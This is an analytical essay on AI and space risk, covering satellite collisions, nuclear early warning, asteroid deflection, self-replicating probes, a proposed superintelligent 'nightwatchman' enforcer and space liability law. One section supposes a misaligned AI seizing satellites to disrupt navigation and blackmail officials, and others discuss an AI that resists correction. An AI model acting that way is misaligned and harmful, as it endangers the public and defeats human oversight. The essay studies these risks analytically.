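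Aviation largely solved the same problem with onboard systems that exchange signals when two airliners get too close and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a human controller's instruction to descend while its onboard system was telling it to climb. Satellites need a similar protocol, and operators would have to agree on when a person may overrule it.

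### Losing satellite services

A debris cascade would unfold slowly, but other events could disable many satellites at once. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) adapts the CRASH Clock to the aftermath of such an explosion. Because the collision rate would change from day to day, the calculation adds it up over time instead of assuming it is constant.

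Losing satellites would affect billions of people. Phone networks and banks take precise time from navigation satellites, and economists at RTI International estimated in 2019 that a GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Some people would die because an ambulance got lost or a storm warning never came. But undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and atomic clocks can replace satellite timing for days or months, depending on the type. People lived without satellites until 1957, and although doing so would be much harder now, losing them would fall far short of extinction.

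An AI system that could disable thousands of satellites through their software could probably attack power grids too. A long power cut would kill more people than the loss of GPS, so the AI would be at least as dangerous if it attacked only power grids.

### Life support

A life-support failure could kill everyone in a settlement. Each person breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, or roughly half a cubic metre. In a Mars habitat with 100 m³ of air per person, the concentration would rise by about half a percentage point a day if the equipment that removes the gas stopped working. People would probably have headaches within a week and lose consciousness after two to three weeks, so they would have time to make repairs. The danger is greater if the AI that runs the equipment also reports the air quality, because a fault in its reporting could hide a fault in the equipment. A cheap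 gas meter with no connection to the AI would remove much of that risk.

Loss of pressure is much faster. In 1971 a valve opened too early on the Soviet capsule Soyuz 11 as it prepared to return to Earth, and its three cosmonauts died within minutes. People on Earth can usually leave a building with bad air, but in space everyone depends on the same machines for air, so an ordinary software fault can kill a much larger share of the people around it. Submarine crews face a similar danger, although they can sometimes surface.

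This may be the clearest example of a harm that space makes worse, but it is still local. Even if a settlement grew to a million people, its destruction would leave more than eight billion alive on Earth.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the most plausible way for a mistake in orbit to cause a global catastrophe. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of its engines within a minute or so of launch, but ground radar can't detect it until it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes later. A government that lost its early-warning satellites would lose about half the time it has to check whether an alarm is real.

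A country that lost its early-warning satellites might suspect that an enemy had disabled them before an attack. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that a country in this position would be much less certain whether it was under attack, and so more likely to escalate. An AI system could start such a crisis by mistake if it steered a spacecraft into one of these satellites or too close to one. The Space Review describes a scenario in which an early-warning satellite is under threat and its own reaction could cause the crisis.

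Close approaches already cause suspicion. In 2021 China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites, and Ormsbee writes that a Chinese source wondered whether SpaceX was deliberately testing how China would react. SpaceX could have blamed software or chance, but China had no way to examine the satellites to check. On the ground, by contrast, investigators can at least recover the wreckage of a drone that strays across a border.

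Warning systems have gone wrong without any such encounter. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles, but they had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. A false alarm in 1979 began on the ground, when a computer put data from a training exercise on the live screens of the American warning centre in Colorado. An AI system that interpreted warning data in a bunker could be as dangerous as one that steered a satellite, or more so, because it would be closer to the people who decide whether to launch.

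Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Such a war could therefore affect most of humanity. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere and whether survivors could rebuild, so it is uncertain whether the war would be an existential catastrophe.

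In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If governments honour that principle, an AI failure in orbit could cause a nuclear war only by misleading people, as the Soviet early-warning system nearly did in 1983.

### Asteroid deflection

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near Earth than will ever hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from. Large natural impacts are so rare that Sagan and Ostro thought misuse could be the greater danger, and they argued against building a deflection system before anyone had found an asteroid that threatened Earth.

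The difficulty of such an attack depends mainly on the asteroid's size. A push along its direction of travel changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so it drifts farther from its old path with each orbit. As a rough rule,

*displacement ≈ 3 × change in speed × time*

Moving an asteroid by the radius of Earth, 6,400 km, in ten years requires changing its speed by about 7 millimetres per second. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART probe into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide, and changed its speed by 2.7 millimetres per second. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide, with roughly 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. A similar impact would move an asteroid of that size only about nine metres in ten years. To steer one that large into Earth, an attacker would need far more force, probably from many nuclear explosions, or an asteroid already on course to miss Earth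 very narrowly.

An impact of that size might kill everyone, and the weapon would have to be in space, so deflection is the best candidate for an existential risk specific to space. But the rest of the March brief's argument doesn't fit it. Moving an asteroid takes years, and in that time astronomers could see its new path and other countries could try to push the asteroid back, so a signal delay of minutes or even hours would hardly matter.

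An asteroid deflection mission needs autonomy only during its final approach. DART steered itself for its last four hours because it had to hit a small target at about 6 km per second, but people had chosen the target years earlier. Richards and colleagues describe a scenario in which an autonomous defence misjudges a threat. Governments can avoid this by not letting a deflection system choose its own target, since it never needs that authority. They would still have to stop hackers, human or AI, from taking control of the system.

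### An AI takeover that uses satellites

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If one broke into hundreds of commercial satellites, it could interfere with navigation signals, cut off ships and remote islands, and search satellite images for secrets to blackmail officials with. This could cause serious disruption and might force some governments to make concessions.

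Keeping power would be much harder. Governments could close the ground stations and switch to cables and atomic clocks, and as a last resort they could destroy some of the satellites. The AI could not replace satellites without factories and rockets on the ground, so its position would weaken while its opponents repaired the damage.

Satellites may not be the best target for hackers. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers broke into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage customers' modems. They disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines, but the satellite was unharmed. Viasat shipped replacement modems to many customers over the following weeks.

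An AI that could seize hundreds of satellites and outwit their operators could probably also attack power grids or help someone make a deadly pathogen. Either could kill far more people than control of the satellites. The satellites would make such an AI somewhat more dangerous, because it could use them to watch troops or delay warnings, but its abilities would be the main threat.

### Does settling space make extinction more or less likely?

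The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space has already made humanity less safe and would eventually threaten its survival. He regards ballistic missiles as space weapons that made nuclear war faster and harder to prevent. He expects settlements on other worlds to develop their own interests and values and become rivals of Earth. People who could move asteroids for mining could also use them as weapons. A distant settlement might also develop technologies that governments on Earth had agreed to restrain, possibly including dangerous AI. Deudney would give up large-scale colonisation and keep the space activities that protect Earth, such as environmental satellites and arms control.

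The usual reply is that people in space settlements could survive an asteroid or a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth, and perhaps return. 80,000 Hours makes this argument but shares some of Deudney's worry. It warns that if groups settle space independently and with few rules, humanity could find it far harder to agree to ban a powerful weapon.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *L* be the chance, over some period, of a disaster that would kill everyone on one world but leave another untouched. Let *G* be the chance of a disaster that would reach both, and *E* the extra risk that expansion itself creates. If the chances are small and each world faces the same local risk, the total risk is roughly

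*one world: L + G*

*two self-sufficient worlds: L² + G + E*

Expansion makes humanity safer if the risk it adds, *E*, is smaller than *L − L²*, where *L* is the chance of losing one world and *L²* is the chance of losing two independently. If *L* is 1%, a second world removes almost all of that risk, so expansion makes humanity safer as long as it adds less than about one percentage point of new risk. Deudney thinks *E* is large, while people who favour settlement think it is small. Nobody has good evidence, because no settlement exists.

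Timing favours Deudney, because a settlement protects humanity only once it can survive without supplies from Earth, and 80,000 Hours says that self-sustaining settlements are a long way off. Mars has an atmosphere about 1% as dense as Earth's, around 50 times the radiation, and toxic soil. Until a settlement there could feed itself and make its own spare parts, the total risk would be *L + G + E*, which is higher than if everyone stayed on Earth. After most disasters, Earth would still be easier to live on than Mars, so well-stocked shelters on Earth might provide much of the same protection sooner and for less money.

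The insurance argument is also weak against misaligned AI. Mars is a refuge from a pandemic because of its physical separation from Earth, but software can reach it by radio in 22 minutes at most. Unless the settlement refused software from Earth and could defend its computers, an AI catastrophe would belong in *G*, which a second world does not reduce.

If the settlers survived a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, a fault in their life-support software that once threatened only a single town could cause human extinction.

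## Does expansion to other stars make the problem different in kind?

The March brief's existential claim holds only if a single machine meets all its premises, and no satellite, rover or habitat in the solar system does. A probe that flies to another star and builds copies of itself there comes much closer, so the strongest case for treating AI in space as a distinct problem starts with such probes.

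Nobody can build such a probe today. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 km per second, would need more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. But known physics allows much faster probes. Some people who study the distant future worry that the first launches would be irreversible. A guest on an 80,000 Hours show argued that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so people may want to settle some things for all their descendants before then.

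### How long could people change their minds?

An order from Earth takes at least 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, but the probe needs time to get there too, and a radio signal can overtake it. If the star is *d* light years away and the probe flies at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, a command reaches the probe before it arrives only if people send it within

*d/v − d*

years of the launch. For the nearest star, that gives:

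| Speed of probe | Travel time | Time after launch in which people can still send a command |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 80% | 5.3 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 4.24 years | 15 days |

A later command would reach a machine that had already landed and perhaps begun to copy itself. Catching the probe with another spacecraft would be harder. A pursuer at 80% of light speed would have to leave within about three years of a probe at 50% to catch it before it landed, and practically nothing could catch a probe at 99%. A fast probe's rules and values therefore have to be right when it leaves.

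Leicht's dead man's switch would not solve this. If people stopped sending permissions, a probe at the nearest star would run out of them a little over four years later, which is slow but would stop a single machine. A self-replicating probe, however, makes its own hardware, so it could build a successor without the switch and replace its chips when they failed. The switch and chip failure limit an orbital data centre because all its hardware comes from Earth.

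### Probes that build more probes

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that does so. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take for humanity to send such probes to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

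An acorn is a natural replicator that can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg think a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms could weigh 30 grams. It would also need a rocket to slow down at its destination. With a fusion rocket and a speed of 80% of light speed, the whole probe would weigh 15 tonnes. After landing on a planet or asteroid, the replicator would use local material to build whatever its program specified, including more probes.

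The energy for the launches would come from the Sun. Machines would mine Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, called a Dyson swarm. Each new collector would power more mining, so the work would speed up. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the machines would take the planet apart in 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four. The swarm could then supply enough energy in about six hours to launch 1.5 billion fusion probes, two for each of 760 million galaxies. The replicators that arrived would repeat the process, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that they could reach nearly every star in two or three generations.

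The 30-gram replicator is the boldest part of the design. An acorn can draw on soil, air and water, but a replicator would need its own mine and chip factory, and nobody knows how to fit those into something that small. Armstrong and Sandberg give an upper limit of 500 tonnes, based on a design that Freitas published in 1980. Launching replicators that heavy would take the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years instead of six hours. That is still brief compared with the age of the galaxy, but a small group might manage to divert six hours of power, whereas a project longer than recorded history would need the lasting support of a whole civilisation.

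NASA considered a more modest replicator in a 1980 summer study. *Advanced automation for space missions* summarises the study, which examined four possible missions, including a lunar factory that would grow by copying itself. The study's chapter on the factory, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon, unpack itself, set up a factory and then make more of itself or any other product its owners wanted.

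In an appendix to that chapter, W. E. Bradley describes a machine shop run by mobile robots and considers how their programs might go wrong. If two copies of the program differed, the robots could consult a third or fourth copy and correct the error. But Bradley's test of a correct program is whether it can replicate, so a probe that had lost a rule against settling on inhabited planets might still pass. Bradley also realises that a robot with a faulty program could act like a virus, using a shop's machines and materials to copy only itself.

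*Realization*, the study's plan for developing the technology, recommends a first mission close to Earth, partly to "permit human intervention if necessary". An interstellar mission would lack that precaution. The full headline of Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* advises working out how to turn the machines off before building them.

Error checking could probably keep random copying mistakes rare, especially if probes reach most stars within three generations. Deliberate changes, and changes an AI makes as it learns, are harder to prevent because the checker would have to distinguish improvements from corruptions.

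### Many actors, each with a small chance of disaster

Even if every probe did what its makers wanted, different makers might want different things. Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that this could be enough to destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation. An asteroid impact or a nuclear war would leave other star systems unharmed, so he looks for disasters that would spread between them.

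Stone's clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a small region of space falls into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Other candidates include strange matter, which might turn ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact, and self-replicating probes built to attack any civilisation they find. Stone thinks someone might start such a disaster deliberately, perhaps to end suffering on an enormous scale, but a reckless experiment would have the same effect. He argues that if a great many star systems each have a tiny chance of starting a disaster like this, one of them eventually will.

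A simple formula shows how the chances add up. If every star system has the same independent chance *p* of starting a disaster in any year, then

*chance of survival = (1 − p)^(number of systems × years)*

A million systems over 10,000 years make ten billion system-years:

| Chance of disaster per system per year | Chance that civilisation survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.005% |
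| 1 in 10 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 90% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99% |

The outcome depends almost entirely on *p*, and nobody can tell whether it is nearer one in a billion or one in a trillion. Over longer periods, even one in a trillion is far too high. A million systems would need a *p* of about one in 100,000 trillion to have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, replied to Stone with a model in which settling other worlds helps at first and later does harm. In any century, each world has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every world. Survivors can resettle a world that fails. For a small number of worlds *n*, the risk to the whole civilisation in a century is therefore roughly

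*0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000*

The risk per century is 10% with one world and 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million, and then rises because each new world adds more danger than protection, reaching 63% with a million worlds. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but in his model the risk added by settlement grows with each new world, whereas it was fixed in the simple model of Deudney's dispute with supporters of settlement.

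### Are the chances independent, constant and real?

Star systems might decide independently, but they all share the same physics. Michael St Jules raised a version of this objection in reply to Stone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can ever cause vacuum decay, and a 50% chance that each system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it every year. A million systems would then have about a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 years, because they would be safe in the first case and almost certainly doomed in the second. Averaging the two cases first and putting one in two billion into the formula would give a survival chance of only 0.7%. Stone does say that his near-certainty applies only if such disasters are possible.

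The risk could also fall over time. With a million systems and a *p* of one in a billion, the chance of disaster in the first century is about 10%. If people halved *p* every century, all later centuries combined would add about as much risk as the first, and civilisation would have an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. But this assumes that the number of systems stays the same. If it doubled every century, halving *p* would only keep the risk per century constant. Ord suggests that most settlements might be unable to cause a galaxy-wide disaster, for example because their people lived in virtual worlds and could not affect anything outside.

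Whether such disasters can happen at all is the hardest question. Stone gives his own guesses:

| Hazard | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

He lists five more, including time travel, and gives each a 10% chance of being possible.

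The high figures for machines, superintelligence and aliens rest on Stone's belief that attackers will eventually defeat any defence. In his reply, Lukas Finnveden says he thinks defenders are more likely to have the advantage. To destroy something from another star system, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the target can move unpredictably. From 4.2 light years away, an attacker sees where the target was 4.2 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after that light left it, the beam would miss by about 265,000 km. A planet can't dodge, so the defenders' advantage would depend on where people lived.

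No defence would work against vacuum decay. Stone bases his 50% on a survey, but Finnveden points out that this figure is for vacuum decay being possible in principle, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample is a 10¹⁰⁰ kg black hole. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg.

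The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so aliens may have had plenty of time to cause such a disaster, yet none has reached Earth. This is weak evidence that such disasters are unlikely, because people could not have observed one that killed them.

Stone said in the discussion that the "probably" in his title means just over 50%. That looks too high, since it relies heavily on attackers having the advantage and on physics that may not exist. But a much lower probability would still justify caution, because nobody could undo the damage.

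### A nightwatchman on every probe

One answer to Stone is to make sure no settlement is completely independent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea, which the AI Futures Project had mentioned briefly in a paper on space governance. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules. The title refers to philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else.

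Forethought argues that punishing crimes afterwards would not work over such distances. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and even then they might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish the conqueror. An enforcer would therefore have to already be there to prevent the crime.

The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in its star system. It would watch large industrial sites, check how people used their computers, and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared the nightwatchman's goals or could not interfere with it. It would stop people from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried another nightwatchman. The inhabitants would govern themselves in all other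 matters.

The rules could also limit races for territory. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes traveling at 99% of light speed could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, compared with 116 million at 50%. Rival groups would therefore have a strong reason to use enormous amounts of energy to go faster. A nightwatchman could hold them all to the same limit.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100% reliable, but much lower reliability might be enough for 10,000 years. If each of a million systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, and its nightwatchman stopped 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the effective *p* would be one in a trillion. The chance of surviving the 10,000 years would then be 99%, compared with 0.005% without nightwatchmen. Over a billion years, however, the same nightwatchmen would almost certainly fail at least once.

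That calculation also holds only if nightwatchmen fail independently. If they were all identical, one design fault could affect every system at once. Engineers could build several designs instead, but Forethought acknowledges that this has a drawback. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is flawed. With ten, the chance that all of them are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 9.6%. Using ten designs would protect better against nightwatchmen that turned on the people they guarded, but worse against vacuum decay, because a single unguarded star system could destroy all the others.

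Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the nightwatchmen new rules, for instance after a vote or when someone discovered another way to destroy the universe. Such warnings would often come too late. If people around one star discovered how to trigger vacuum decay and did so the next day, a warning sent immediately after the discovery would reach other stars only one day before the destruction. The nightwatchmen would therefore have to recognise dangerous experiments that nobody had thought of when they left. This is one reason Forethought suggests waiting until technology is close to its limits before anyone sets out.

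#### What the proposal asks of alignment

The plan works only if people have already solved alignment, the problem of preventing misaligned AI. They would have to solve it to an unusually high standard, because the nightwatchman would be strong enough to overrule everyone around it and would have to keep to a narrow task for millions of years. Forethought hopes mathematically verified software will make this possible. But verification can show only that a program meets its specification, so the nightwatchman would enforce any mistake in the specification.

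Some of the rules would be very hard to specify. To forbid astronomical suffering, the developers would need to define which computer programs can suffer. Philosophers disagree about this, and a nightwatchman with the wrong definition might allow torture or forbid harmless simulations.

#### The danger of permanent tyranny

Tyrannies on Earth have ended because rulers died, soldiers refused orders or other countries intervened. A nightwatchman would not die or need soldiers, and neighbouring star systems would have their own nightwatchmen enforcing the same rules. If the rules were unjust, or if one group secretly controlled the updates, people might never be able to escape.

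Even a rule that seems modest, such as protecting property, could be disastrous if it were permanent. If American legislators had written a permanent property code in 1800, it would have protected slavery. Forethought recognises that a code could prevent moral progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, and that people could find ways around it or rewrite it for their own purposes if it is too narrow or too easy to change.

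Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. That would end the surveillance, but only after many billions of years. More importantly, Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody can guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

That condition is sensible, but if the guarantee proves impossible, it doesn't address the danger Stone describes. Stone's alternatives are to stay in the solar system and use probes only to gather resources, or to ban interstellar travel until people have solved the problem. Someone would also have to enforce a ban, although watching launches from one solar system would be much easier than watching experiments in a million solar systems.

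### Would superintelligence settle the matter first?

Many of the people who replied to Stone think he is worrying about the wrong stage. Finnveden expects interstellar travel to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will come first and, if people have solved alignment, will have plenty of time to devise a solution. Another commenter, Buck, predicts that people will send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. If they are right, today's decisions about starships will probably be irrelevant.

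The forecasts Stone cites support them. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median prediction for the first interstellar mission carrying people was 2248, with a 25% chance by 2116. Stone replies that a mission could still leave before anyone has an aligned superintelligence. He concedes that early ships would be slow and that faster ones launched many years later could overtake them. The first launch would therefore probably not be the point of no return.

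The better reply to Finnveden is that a superintelligence would have an owner, or at least instructions, and that early control of the solar system's resources could determine whose instructions it followed. Industry that copies itself grows exponentially, so a small lead can become decisive. If a company's factories doubled every year, a rival that grew at the same rate but started a year later would always be half its size. With monthly doubling, the rival would be 1/4,096 its size.

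At the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a thousandth of a complete Dyson swarm would produce about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, roughly six billion times what humanity uses now. Its owner could probably prevent anyone else from launching probes, and could choose the rules its own probes carried. Other governments might notice the construction too late, because in Armstrong and Sandberg's model most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four years of a 31-year project.

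One weakness of this argument is that anyone who can build self-copying factories in space can presumably build them on Earth too, where they would be close to customers, engineers and spare parts. The struggle for control could be settled on Earth before anyone had mined much of Mercury. Rivals would also have years to copy the technology, sabotage it or demand a share. Early control of space resources therefore matters most if no country or company has become dominant on Earth and self-copying industry grows much faster in space than on Earth.

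Even so, if the owner of the first large self-replicating industry can decide who goes to the stars, the decision that matters may come long before 2248, and it concerns mines and factories rather than starships.

### A space problem, or alignment with no second attempt?

If a chatbot on Earth behaves badly, its developer can usually retrain or withdraw it. The developer of a probe near another star could do neither, so distance seems to be the essential problem.

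Distance may make little difference for a superintelligent system. If it had the wrong goals and could resist correction, its developers might not get a second chance even if it ran in a nearby building. Sending it to another star would be reckless, but they would have made their mistake before the launch. Distance matters more for a weaker machine, because it can take away the chance to correct a mistake. A simple replicator with a faulty program would be a nuisance on the Moon, where people could disable it with robots or missiles. Around another star, the same machine could copy itself for years before anyone on Earth learned of the fault, and it might have sent out probes of its own by the time help arrived.

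Stone's argument about independent actors would hold even if every AI worked perfectly. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship carrying human couples and a factory would count as a von Neumann probe, because its passengers could have children and build more ships. Their descendants might come to hold very different values and might cause a disaster without any AI. This part of the problem is specific to space, but it concerns how to govern people who live too far apart to govern one another. The nightwatchman proposal would turn it into an alignment problem by having a machine govern them.

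Expansion to other stars changes the problem in one way that expansion to orbit, the Moon and Mars does not. Regulators who make a mistake with the first orbital data centres can correct it when operators replace those centres. A self-replicating probe would build its own replacements, and regulators could be sure of controlling only the first probe.

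## Do existing space law and AI law already cover AI in orbit?

An orbital data centre has an identifiable owner, a licence and a government responsible for it, unlike a probe at another star. The main space treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s and never mention software. Newer AI laws in Europe and the United States apply to companies wherever they keep their chips. The best case for treating AI in space as ordinary AI governance starts with how much these laws already cover.

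### Which government is responsible

All the major space powers have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In the text that the United Nations (2002) published, four articles matter most for AI:

- Under Article VI, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space, and those companies need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".
- Under Article VII, a launching state is liable for damage that the object causes to other countries or their people. Launching states include the state that launches an object, the state that procures its launch and the state that lends its territory or facility.
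- Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space.
- Under Article IX, states must act with due regard for each other's interests, and must consult first if they have reason to believe that a planned activity could cause harmful interference.

These duties apply whether a person or software controls the spacecraft. If software changes a satellite's orbit on its own, the same states are responsible as if an engineer had commanded the change.

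Article VI goes further than ordinary international law, under which a state is not usually responsible for what private companies do, as the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) explains. If an American company's AI model, running in a Malaysian data centre, wrecked a Brazilian factory's machinery, the factory's owner could sue the company. But no treaty settles which government should have been supervising the model, and neither the United States nor Malaysia would normally owe Brazil anything. If the same company's satellite fell on the factory, the United States would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong.

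The treaty is less clear about which state is "appropriate". Most scholars think it is at least the state with jurisdiction over the object. The Institute's working group imagined a satellite operated from one country, with AI developed in a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The group could not agree on which country should supervise it. One member argued that the developer's country could be responsible, because it may be the only one able to oversee software updates. Others preferred the operator's country. They probably have the better argument, because an operator can refuse an update, and spreading responsibility across every supplier's government would leave none of them clearly in charge.

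It can also be unclear which agency within the responsible country should supervise AI in orbit. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the FCC licenses radio links and a third agency licenses satellites that photograph Earth. None is clearly responsible for supervising what a satellite computes. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise new kinds of space activity. American officials presented their plans in Vienna the following April, at an event listed in UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026). But there is no agreed minimum for "continuing supervision". A government that checked a data centre's radio and orbit but ignored its AI models could argue that it was complying with the treaty.

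### The claim of a legal vacuum

In a JURIST commentary, the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma calls orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships" that no subpoena or democratic audit can reach, yet he accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware. He also misreads Article VI as placing a satellite under the supervision of its launching state. A satellite can have several launching states, so his reading would make the supervisor harder to identify than it is under the treaty.

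His main example is a data breach 500 km above the Earth. He asks which regulator could issue a warrant, since no court can seize the server and the United States has no treaty duty to enforce Indian or European privacy law. But an Indian regulator can't seize a server in Texas either, and the United States has no general duty to enforce Indian privacy law there. Regulators instead act against the company. The EU's data protection law covers firms that offer services to people in Europe, wherever they process the data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 similarly requires providers under US jurisdiction to give investigators data they control, even if they store it abroad.

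The FCC has already punished an American company for launching satellites without its approval. In 2017 it refused to license four satellites built by Swarm Technologies because it feared they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket, and later paid a $900,000 penalty. American law clearly applied to the company, but the penalty came after the satellites were in orbit and could not undo the launch.

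Moving data centres to orbit does take away the host country's power over them. On the ground, that country can send inspectors or police even if the owner and the customers are foreign, as Ireland can with American data centres in Dublin. If the owners moved the work to satellites, Ireland would lose this power, and the only territorial powers left would belong to the state of registry, usually the company's own. Countries that require local data storage to keep some hold over foreign companies would lose a lot of legal authority, while American regulators would lose little.

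Plenty of law applies in orbit, but most of it comes from a few countries. Sharma's worry that poorer countries will depend on infrastructure they can't govern is more convincing than his claim that nobody can govern it.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires stations and vehicles on the Moon to be open to representatives of other countries, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice. A Chinese inspector would therefore have a better legal claim to visit an American data centre on the Moon than one in Virginia. The treaty gives no such right to visit satellites in orbit.

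### Flags of convenience

An AI company could try to register its spacecraft in a country with lighter regulation, as many shipowners do with their ships. Nearly half of the world's merchant shipping, by tonnage, sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Most of the owners are based elsewhere and choose these flags for low taxes, cheaper crews or lighter regulation.

Some small countries have already been willing to use their status as states to help satellite ventures. Around 1990, Tonga claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit and rented some of those it obtained to foreign operators. In 2021, Rwanda notified the ITU of plans for more than 300,000 satellites, in connection with a company founded by an American entrepreneur. These filings reserve frequencies and orbits but don't settle who has jurisdiction.

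Registering the satellites might also be easy. Only a launching state can register a satellite, but a state that procures the launch counts as one. The treaties do not define "procure", and according to the International Institute of Space Law, lawyers have proposed meanings that range from financing a launch to benefiting from it. A small country might qualify by signing the launch contract.

The shipping analogy is weaker on who pays for damage. If a Liberian-flagged tanker spills oil, its owner, the insurers and an international fund pay, not Liberia. But a country that registers a satellite is itself liable if the satellite kills people on the ground, and the treaties set no upper limit. The country that provided the launch site is also liable, even if the satellite is later sold. The United States would therefore have a reason to refuse to launch a badly supervised foreign fleet, while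 a port has no comparable stake in the ships that leave it.

Shipping also offers a partial remedy. Ports inspect visiting ships and can detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. Satellites don't visit ports, but a company licensed in Rwanda would still need the FCC's permission to serve American customers over its own radio links, and many other countries have similar rules. These rules give regulators little control over a company that sells nothing in their country, such as one developing a model for its own use. For now, flags of convenience look manageable, because the largest fleets need American rockets and rich customers. They would be a more serious problem if several countries could launch heavy satellites cheaply and were competing for the business.

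### Who pays when two satellites collide

The Liability Convention of 1972 contains the detailed rules on compensation. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the object damages another country's space object in space, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The convention doesn't cover harm to the launching state's own nationals, so if a Starlink satellite hit another American company's satellite, that company would have to rely on American law.

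Governments have barely tested these rules. In 1978 the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. After Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim under the convention, so there is no ruling on what counts as fault in orbit.

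Suppose a satellite from country A and one from country B, both steered by neural networks, are about to pass close to each other. A's satellite climbs and B's descends, each to avoid the other, and they collide. A fragment then destroys a satellite from country C, and another falls on a warehouse in country D. Nobody can explain why either network chose its manoeuvre or show that either operator was careless.

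| Loss | What the claimant must prove | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A's satellite, $40 million | fault on B's side | none |
| B's satellite, $10 million | fault on A's side | none |
| C's satellite, $20 million | fault on A's or B's side | none |
| D's warehouse, $1 million | that the debris came from the collision | $1 million |

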